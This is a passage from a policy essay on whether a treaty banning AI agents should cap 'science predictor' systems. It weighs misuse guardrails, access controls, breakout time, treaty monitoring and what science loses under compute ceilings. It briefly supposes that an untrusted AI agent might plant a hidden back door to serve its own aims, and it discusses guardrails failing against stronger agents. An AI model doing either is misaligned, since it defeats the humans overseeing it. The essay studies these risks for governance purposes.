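Restrictions on materials should remain more effective, because even a very good answer can't supply a controlled substance. Suppliers can verify their customers and refuse suspicious orders however capable predictors become. DNA screening is a partial exception, since it depends on recognising a dangerous design. Chan and colleagues want suppliers to screen for what a sequence does as well as for its resemblance to known hazards. Small machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would need the same checks built in.

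None of this would do much to stop a state laboratory that has its own staff and supplies. Such a laboratory may mainly lack knowledge, and a better predictor would supply more of it.

### Guardrails and restricted access

LawZero addresses misuse with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Judging whether an answer is risky is harder than judging whether it is true, because the risk depends on who is asking and why, and a poisoner may word a question exactly as a chemist would.

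Misuse is also harder to block because it is rare. Suppose 10 million people use a predictor and 100 of them want to build a weapon. A guardrail that stops 99% of the malicious users and wrongly stops 1% of the others would block 99 would-be attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, and one attacker would get through. That might be acceptable with a mediocre predictor, but the attacker could do more damage with a more capable one.

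Safeguards against misuse can also catch harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the requests were harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

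A developer can also vary the safeguards by user. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model, initially limiting its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Most users face something like a capability cap in a few sensitive fields, even though the model itself has none.

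Controlling access and monitoring use may be a better response to misuse than a general cap on capability, as long as the predictor stays on its developer's servers. The developer can then verify users, watch for suspicious patterns and withdraw access. A more capable predictor might also make a better guardrail, since it would be better at identifying dangerous answers.

But restricted access gets harder to maintain as the predictor becomes more valuable. Thieves have more reason to steal the weights, and employees with access may be tempted to misuse them. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate danger because they can bypass the checks that outsiders face. A government that runs its own predictor for weapons research could leave out the guardrail. None of these controls works once the weights are released, so the case for a ceiling is much stronger for openly released predictors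 than for hosted ones.

### What defenders gain

Predictors can also help people prevent harm, and a ceiling would limit that too. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about AI and cyber attacks. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the letter said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. It also warned that defenders had limited time to do so, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put at months.

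The cryptography findings suggest how this might work, because the two companies found the weaknesses while they could still warn people and replacements were available. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green had already written that AI could hardly have become good at breaking ciphers at a better time, because the world was replacing the old ones and needed to test the new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a ceiling that binds only law-abiding developers could leave defenders worse off.

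This reply depends on defenders getting the answer first and having time to use it. A better predictor would shorten the search for a weakness, but a hospital would still need time and money to replace its software. The advantage could therefore shift to attackers as capability rises, especially if everyone gets access at once. In the longer run, it might shift back to defenders if predictors helped engineers prove that programs had no exploitable flaws.

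Biology offers no such prospect. A predictor might identify a vaccine candidate within a day of an outbreak, but researchers would still have to test it, and factories would have to make enough for everybody. Chan and colleagues suggest giving qualified defenders privileged access to the best models and using AI to help detect new pathogens. These measures would give defenders a head start, but they wouldn't help much if a new pathogen spread faster than people could make and distribute the vaccine.

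## Whether an exemption without a ceiling would be credible to rivals and the public

A country that gives up AI agents has to trust its rivals to do the same. If the exemption has no ceiling, China and the United States could each lawfully own the science predictor, and each would know that the other could turn it into a very capable agent. Inspectors might confirm every week that the system only answers questions, but its owner could still change it after an inspection. A rival therefore cares how quickly a permitted system could become a prohibited one, and whether anybody could intervene in time.

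Treaty designers have written very little about exempting powerful predictors, and no government appears to have taken a public position on the question. Most of the relevant arguments are about pausing all frontier AI, so applying them to an exemption requires some extrapolation.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a party that abandons the rules needs to go from permitted systems to a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time between starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. If the other parties can notice and respond within that time, a cheater has much less to gain.

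Suppose a prohibited agent takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including any compute already spent on a predictor. If the law caps predictors at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheat who starts from the best legal predictor still needs 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 99% of the total. Without a cap, the cheat may already have a predictor trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If converting it into an agent takes 5% of the compute used to train it, roughly the share DeepSeek reported for R1, the cheat needs only 5 × 10²⁴ more FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute needed under the cap.

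The breakout time is the remaining compute divided by the speed of the cheat's chips. A thousand H100 chips deliver about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

| Starting point | Compute still needed | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor capped at 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 years | 115 days | 11 days |
| Uncapped predictor, conversion at 5% of training cost | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 58 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
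| Uncapped predictor, conversion as costly as training | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |

In the last row, the uncapped predictor gives the cheat no head start over training an agent from scratch. The amount xAI spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 suggests that the best agents may be closer to this row than to the one above it. However, a superhuman predictor could advise on how to design the agent, which might reduce the 10²⁶ FLOP needed. If a simple loop around the predictor is enough to make a prohibited agent, the cheat needs no further training, and breakout takes only as long as writing the software.

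Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips would have to keep them secret for three years under the ceiling, but for only two months without it. A government that openly broke the agreement, using 100,000 chips, would need only 11 days even with the ceiling. Sanctions would not work that quickly, so the other parties would have to disable the chips. The ceiling therefore does more to prevent secret cheating than open defiance.

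Scher and colleagues accept some breakout risk. They considered destroying existing AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth losing the use of the chips. Supporters of an uncapped exemption could likewise argue that predictors are useful enough to justify some breakout risk. But Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they think inspectors can tell whether somebody is training a new AI. They think it is much harder to check that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous work, which is what inspectors would have to do with an uncapped predictor.

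### How much monitoring rivals would pay for

Better monitoring can make up for a short breakout time, but it costs money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival does. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the rival has about a 32% chance of catching it in time, because

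0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

If the rival has 12 months to respond, a fairly slow monitoring system that takes 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme gives it that chance. The uncapped predictor in the second row of the table cuts the response time to a twentieth, or 18 days, so monitoring must uncover a programme in about seven weeks on average. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for monitoring that takes less than 18 months on average, because it would cost more than the country gains from the agreement. The agreement is therefore possible with the longer response time but not the shorter one.

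Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and did not model an exemption for predictors. But the twentyfold difference in monitoring depends only on the difference in response time, not on the payoffs.

A ceiling wouldn't keep the response time constant either. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause, so a cheat can catch up faster the later it starts. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.74 months after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being possible after 18.9 months, although cheaper monitoring or joint safety research would extend that period.

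### Agreeing on a number

Negotiators may find it easier to agree on a number than on a definition of agency. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often contain numerical caps because these prevent disputes over wording. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to define a "large" bomb.

Agency has no such unit. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that people have defined AI agents in various ways. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reports that it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, which have produced three reports on terminology. Even with an agreed definition, a laboratory could relabel its work on agents as work on predictors.

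A regime with a ceiling on predictors would still need a definition that separates them from agents if it treated agents more strictly. But mistakes would matter less, because an agent wrongly classed as a predictor couldn't exceed the ceiling.

A numerical cap can also be hard to negotiate. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that includes national caps on robots and computing power. The LessWrong review *plan a by ai 2040* predicts that these caps will be the hardest part of the deal because no figure is obviously fair to both countries. A limit on each model is the same for everyone, so it avoids the question of national shares, but whoever is ahead will reach it first and may object.

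A limit based on compute needs less judgment than one based on a test score, which also requires the two countries to trust whoever runs the test. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI.

### A race among exempt systems

If a treaty limits agents but not predictors, money, chips and researchers will probably move into predictors. Companies that can't sell agents will compete to sell the best predictor. Governments will want one at least as good as their rivals', partly for the science and partly in case the treaty fails. This could be good as long as everyone complies, because it might produce new medicines and better guardrails. But if the treaty collapsed, the parties would begin a race to build agents with much more advanced technology than they had when they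 signed.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which would pause software progress from about 2030 but let the world keep adding chips. Forethought expects total compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. Under an uncapped exemption, the parties would accumulate superhuman predictors as well as chips.

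Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants countries to be able to reverse the progress they make under the deal. If it breaks down, they would destroy the data centres built since it began. That wouldn't work well for predictors, because a trained predictor is a file, and inspectors can't confirm that nobody kept a copy the way they can watch a data centre being demolished. A ceiling would at least limit how capable any remaining copy could be.

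A race could also bring rivals level, which would leave less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a country six months behind normally needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the rival.

### An incident with an exempt system

Voters are unlikely to read LawZero's theorem, so they will probably judge an exemption by what happens under it. A government might ban dangerous agents and assure the public that predictors are safe because they have no goals. Somebody could then run a legal predictor in a loop, creating an agent that shuts down a hospital network. The government's claim about the predictor might still be true, but its opponents could point out that the law had allowed a superhuman system that a competent programmer could turn into a weapon. Support might then fall for the whole regime, including the parts that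 were working.

This is a guess about politics, but some agreements have ended mainly for reasons other than their terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points to New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which was suspended in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026.

A ceiling would make the worst incidents less likely, but a capped predictor could still help someone do serious harm. Officials who had called the ceiling safe would then have the same problem as officials who had relied on the system's lack of goals.

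### What a low ceiling costs

An exemption is supposed to win over people who would otherwise oppose restrictions on AI, and a low ceiling could lose their support. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list slower benefits from AI among the main drawbacks of a halt, even though they favour one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

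Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to join by letting members make and use AI chips under supervision and generally denying chips to everyone else. Access to an improving science predictor would be a better reward than permission to keep running old chatbots, so a lower ceiling would reduce what a country gains by joining.

Gan's formula can show how large a loss an agreement could survive. Compliance is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so each gains 1.5 from the agreement. Suppose a ceiling preserves the 12 months of response time, but each country loses 0.3 in science and medicine, with the other payoffs unchanged. Cheating becomes relatively more attractive, so monitoring has to uncover a secret programme in about 20 months on average, down from 31. But each country now gains only 1.2 from the agreement, so it won't pay for monitoring that takes less than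 about 22 months. No level of monitoring meets both limits, and the agreement fails. If the loss is 0.2, the agreement survives. In this example, a ceiling makes an agreement possible by lengthening the response time, but only if it preserves most of what the parties hoped to gain.

Governments already worry about falling behind. The Center for American Progress (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was talking about a pause, not about predictors, but a government that shares his view might accept limits on agents if its laboratories could keep improving predictors. It would be less likely to accept limits on both.

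A ceiling that stays low for too long may also help countries that cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks a country could hide about 1.5% of its compute, and a secret project using that compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The advantage would be larger the weaker everyone else's permitted AI systems were by then. Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. Under Plan A, the two countries would therefore raise the capability ceiling together, at the same rate, and make the resulting systems available to the whole world.

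### Keeping the ceiling up to date

A fixed compute ceiling also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a predictor trained within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today after one year, and one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today after about 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress.

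Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research would slow this down, but they would be hard to combine with an exemption meant to encourage better predictors, since many methods developed for predictors might also work for agents. If the research continued, regulators would have to cut the compute limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady, and companies would probably fight each cut.

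Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would test newly trained models to see whether the limits still made sense. But an emergency cut would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so a country with better algorithms could block a cut that its rival considered urgent. The parties would also hold a full review every three years, but over that time an unchanged limit would allow 27 times as much.

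Plan A leaves even more undecided. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would monitor and deter each other, but has no procedures for making decisions. If the countries disagreed about whether it was safe to raise the ceiling, they would have to work out how to settle the dispute while they were in it.

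## What science would lose under a ceiling

Gan's example suggests that an agreement's survival could depend on how much science loses under a ceiling. Developers have published enough about their models to show which ones a given ceiling would have blocked. This section counts only the losses from capping predictors. A ban on agents would also cause losses, such as giving up laboratories that plan and run their own experiments, but a country would bear those with or without a ceiling.

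### Scientific models on either side of 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the lowest of the proposed ceilings, so it would affect the most existing science. One model above it is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA from every domain of life. Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each unit of data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

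6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report the same figure and estimate the compute of several other models, including 1.07 × 10²⁴ for ESM3, which designs proteins. ESM3's developers also give a figure just over 10²⁴ in Biohub's *ESM3*.

AlphaFold 2 took far less compute. According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, Evo 2 used about 150 times as much as AlphaFold, which implies roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold. Its training time, which *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) lists as about ten days on Google's TPU v3 chips, also suggests a total well below 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days would take more than a thousand H100s, which are much faster chips. *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science*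 (2025) puts the model at only about 93 million parameters, and that much hardware would be implausible for a model of that size.

The same survey describes AlphaFold 3 as similar in overall architecture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. That would put AlphaFold 3 at around 10²³ FLOP or less.

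| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein structures | Roughly 10²² | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures, with a wider range of uses | Probably 10²³ or less | Probably not |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Models protein sequences | 6 × 10²³ | No |
| ESM3, largest version | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes, by 7% |
| Evo 2, largest version | Predicts the effects of mutations and designs DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
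| DeepSeek-V3 | General language model | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | General language model | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Grok-3 | General language model | More than 10²⁶ | Yes |

ESM3's developers could have stayed under the ceiling by ending training slightly early. The Evo 2 team, Brixi and colleagues, would have had to train on less than half of their DNA data or shrink the model to about 18 billion parameters. The resulting model would probably have been somewhat worse but still useful. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter version with about 10²³ FLOP. Compared with that version, the full-size model was more sensitive to deletions in the genes for two kinds of small RNA, and its scores tracked the stability of human RNA more closely.

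The improvement from Evo 1 to Evo 2 was much larger. When the researchers had each model generate a small bacterial genome, nearly 70% of the genes from Evo 2 resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1. Evo 2 used about 180 times as much compute, but it also had more varied data and a new network design, so compute alone doesn't explain the improvement.

People who study these models disagree about how much compute matters. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. Latent Space's *ESM* reports that the ESM protein models improve predictably with compute. Both could be right, because some kinds of data are plentiful and others are scarce. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted about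 7 billion known protein sequences but only 213,000 experimentally determined protein structures. Developers can use more compute to learn more from the sequences, but they need laboratories to measure more structures.

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect any of this for some time. The cap is more than 400 times the compute used to train Evo 2. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, growing from Evo 2's level to the cap would take almost five years.

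The other rules in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty might hold biology back more than its ceiling would. Developers may use only approved techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and AlphaFold 2 is already close to that threshold. Evo 2 used a new network design that trained up to three times as fast as earlier designs on sequences of a million letters. Inspectors might have refused to approve that design because it could also speed up general language models. However, the treaty allows exceptions for medicine, which could cover both Evo 2 and ESM3.

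Scientists also use general models, and every general model in the table exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Some of those researchers presumably only wanted help with their English, which a capped chatbot could provide. But Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. A new general predictor trained at the treaty's limit would use less than 1% of the training compute of any of those models.

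### Mathematics from a single prompt

The loss could be larger in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

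On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

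The October results seem to depend much more on the model's capability than on its agency. The model works from a single prompt without further steering, and any good or harm it does comes from the text it writes. If it ran without tools, it would pass Osmond and Jego's test for a non-agentic system. It would probably fail the stricter test based on the three pillars, because developers usually train such models by rewarding them for correct solutions. The results therefore suggest that a system can do original mathematics with very few affordances, but not that it could have learned to do so without goal-directed training.

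Some evidence also comes from the natural sciences. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite a study of scientific agents in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffolding for 1.5%. The balance surely depends on the task, since SWE-agent's loop made a large difference in fixing software bugs.

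The science predictor would need help with mathematics, because a 98% probability that a conjecture is true is not a proof. In Fornasiere and colleagues' design, the generator could propose proof steps, the estimator could rate how promising they are, and Lean could reject the invalid ones.

Whether a capped system could do the same depends on what the cap takes away. Errors add up over a long proof as they do over a long plan, so a system with 98% accuracy per step would write a correct 1,000-step proof in a single pass only about once in 600 million tries. But checking and retrying can make up for many errors. If Lean checks each step and the system can retry those that fail, it needs only about 1,020 attempts at individual steps to finish the proof.

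Making many attempts and checking them with Lean is a poor substitute for ideas. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings a proof closer, and on a problem that has been open for over 40 years the hard part is presumably finding the right approach. A system with a one in ten chance of finding it per attempt has slightly better than even odds after seven attempts, but a system with a one in ten million chance needs about seven million attempts for the same odds.

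A system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today probably couldn't have produced the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods would bring a system that could produce them under the limit in about four years if it needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, and in a little over six if it needs 10²⁷. Mathematicians would therefore lose a few years. They would lose much more if regulators kept lowering the limit to hold capability steady, or if restrictions on research stopped the algorithms from improving.

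### Where experiments set the pace

Mathematicians can check an answer with unusually little effort. Bisht and colleagues compare this with the search for better battery materials. A proof checker takes seconds, while a quantum-mechanical simulation of a material takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability. Making the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast with medicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

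Suppose a new drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of tests. An uncapped predictor that did the thinking instantly would cut the total from ten years to nine. A capped predictor that needed a month for the thinking would cut it to nine years and one month, so in this example the ceiling would delay the drug by only a month.

But this calculation assumes that the number of tests stays the same. If one compound in 20 works, the chemist has to test 20 on average to find one. If a better predictor picks compounds that work one time in five, she has to test only five. Expensive experiments limit how fast science goes, but they also make each good prediction more valuable.

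A predictor can also help her choose experiments that tell her more. In the earlier example, theory A of the disease had a probability of 0.7 and theory B had 0.3, and the drug worked with probability 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B. Researchers measure what a test is expected to reveal in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The expected gain is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if she knew which theory was right:

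0.893 − (0.7 × 0.469 + 0.3 × 0.722) ≈ 0.35 bits

Another test might succeed 60% of the time under A and 50% under B. It would yield only about 0.006 bits, so she would have to repeat it dozens of times to learn as much. Bengio and colleagues plan to train an experiment generator that favours tests with high expected information gain.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) tested a similar idea on benchmark problems from physics, chemistry and genetics. The system chose experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses and recovered the underlying mechanisms with fewer queries than earlier methods. The gain came from a better way of choosing experiments, which a capped predictor could also use.

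A more capable predictor won't necessarily pick better compounds, because the information it needs may not be published. Bisht and colleagues point out that papers leave out most failed experiments and the experimenters' practical know-how. In one case they describe, researchers trained a model on old, unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain crystals, and the conditions it then chose worked more often than those chosen by experienced chemists. If missing data are the main obstacle, a government could do more for chemistry by paying laboratories to publish their failures than by raising the ceiling.

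Scientists seem to prefer hypotheses that are likely to be true. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the researchers' own recent papers, and 6,749 replied. A hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as its novelty or feasibility did. This preference was strongest in biology and medicine. Bao and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the high cost of failed experiments in those fields, but they didn't measure those costs.

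Estimating such probabilities is what Scientist AI is for, and existing models aren't good at it. Bao and colleagues asked three of them to judge the hypotheses, and none of the models' judgments had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. They also trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and it did up to 27% better than the strongest alternatives at picking the hypothesis a scientist would rate higher. Here, too, the right data helped more than size. The ratings are opinions, though, so the model may have learned the scientists' tastes rather than which hypotheses are true.

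*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates that AI-generated ideas have 21.3% less potential impact than human papers that build on the same work. Of the 12 fields it covers, only mathematics shows no significant gap. The measure is crude because it scores an idea by the citations of similar papers and only weakly predicts the citations of real papers. Still, the result fits the view that mathematics would lose the most under a ceiling.

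Experiments may not remain the bottleneck. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found only nine AI systems that ran the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back. Outsiders had confirmed the cycle with physical experiments for just one, a 2020 materials system that predates today's language models. Since then, in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents have guided several rounds of laboratory work on short DNA molecules that bind to chosen targets. The agents detected in the raw data that the candidates were also binding to the wrong targets, and switched to other structures. Psychologists can already automate the whole cycle by recruiting participants online, according to *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026).

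These systems are agents, so a regime would restrict them anyway. But cheaper experiments would also help a human chemist who works with a predictor. If a robot can test her compounds overnight, the time she spends waiting for a good suggestion matters more, and the delay caused by a ceiling, which was a month in nine years, may become a large part of each project.

### A guardrail weaker than the agent

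Scientist AI's designers require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a ceiling would prevent them from using their system to guard agents above that ceiling, a loss other scientists wouldn't face. A weaker guardrail may fail to identify why a proposed action is dangerous, and an agent can make many proposals. If a guardrail misses 0.1% of harmful proposals, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 harmful proposals will get through.

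Supporters of a ceiling can reply that the guardrail only has to be as capable as agents under the same cap. Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal capability, but the operator could narrow a small gap by running the guardrail longer on each action.

This reply works for new general agents but less well for existing ones, which Scher and colleagues' treaty would let people keep running. A new guardrail trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might have to check agents trained with 100 times as much compute. LawZero could instead turn an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which was its short-term plan in 2025, but it would lose the stronger safety guarantees. The extra training would also have to stay within the treaty's limit for existing models. The ceiling would therefore push LawZero towards the version of its design that it trusts less.

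Narrow agents are another difficulty. A regime might allow an agent that runs a chemistry laboratory and has more knowledge of chemistry than any capped general predictor. A specialised guardrail could match the agent's knowledge of chemistry, but might lack the broader knowledge needed to predict what somebody could do with the product.

A criminal group or a country that hasn't signed on to the regime might train an agent far above the ceiling, and Bengio and colleagues accept that treaties can't rule this out. The agent's owner won't install a LawZero guardrail, however capable the guardrail is, so defenders would have to put the predictor in front of whatever the agent might attack. A company that makes DNA to order could ask the predictor how likely a sequence is to be part of a weapon, and a bank could ask the same about a piece of code. A capped predictor might miss a design by a much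 stronger agent. This is a good reason to let some defenders use a more capable predictor, but it doesn't require letting everyone build one.

### Research on safe superintelligence

Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to help with research on safe superintelligent agents. They think humanity might need such an agent to defend itself against a rogue one. They don't want an ordinary agent to design it, because that agent might add a hidden back door to serve its own aims.

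A ceiling could delay the research needed to lift it, because alignment researchers would have to work with weaker tools.

How much weaker depends on the kind of work. Some of it is mathematics, such as proving that no training method can give a certain guarantee. Lean can check a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it, so researchers could use a proof from an agent they didn't trust. They would need an honest predictor for the parts that Lean can't check, especially whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system. That is also the open question about LawZero's own theorem.

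It would be hard to know how far to trust the predictor's answers here, because there is no record of superintelligent agents to test them against. A system that has been right about chemistry for years might still be badly calibrated on this subject. The answers could also help somebody who wanted to build a superintelligent agent and didn't much care whether it was safe. Scher and colleagues are prepared to wait decades, so they may consider a ceiling worthwhile even if it slows this research.

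### How long science can wait

In his chapter for Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that without superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He writes that people have barely begun to use the systems they have, and that many of the best scientific models are narrow ones that fit easily within his compute limits. He would rather give millions of human scientists better tools than fill a server farm with digital geniuses. He admits that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost".

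Aguirre is defending a ban on uncontrollable general systems, and his cap on tools is a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. His argument therefore gives their ceiling much weaker support. He also argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because people can still build the more capable systems later and almost everyone will benefit. That is true for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die in the meantime. Suppose a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. If a ceiling delayed it by four years, 400,000 people would die who could have been saved. If a capped predictor could find the same treatment with a delay of only a month, the number would be about 8,000.

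Bengio and colleagues come close to Aguirre on this point. They wrote in 2025 that most research concerns a single field, so narrow models "might be sufficient (for now)". This weakens the case for exempting a general predictor however capable it is, at least until scientists face problems that narrow models can't handle. For those problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest distilling narrow models from a more powerful, general Scientist AI, so that they gain some of its ability to generalise. A ceiling that ruled out the general system would also prevent scientists from making these distilled models. Scientists could still train models like AlphaFold directly on data from their own field, if they had enough of it.

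## Ways to write a ceiling: compute, tested capability, field of use and access

A ceiling must be defined by something inspectors can check. A law could limit the computation used to train a predictor, or ban systems that score too high on capability tests. It could also set different limits for different fields, such as weather and viruses, or leave the predictor's capability alone and restrict who may use it. These forms differ in how much they weaken the agents people could make from a predictor, how much misuse they prevent, whether rivals would trust them, and how much they hinder science.

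### Limits on training compute

A compute ceiling prohibits training a predictor with more than a set number of FLOP. Inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, so they don't have to agree on what the model can do. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP are both compute ceilings. However, a fixed limit allows more capable predictors over time, because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute.

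If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.83 a year, or about 23 over three years. A fixed compute limit would then, after three years, permit capabilities that first required about 23 times as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study for the eight-month halving time.

Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The published estimates it collects range from 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of two months.

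| Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Who gives it | After three years, a fixed limit permits what first took | Time until a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits what takes 10²⁶ now |
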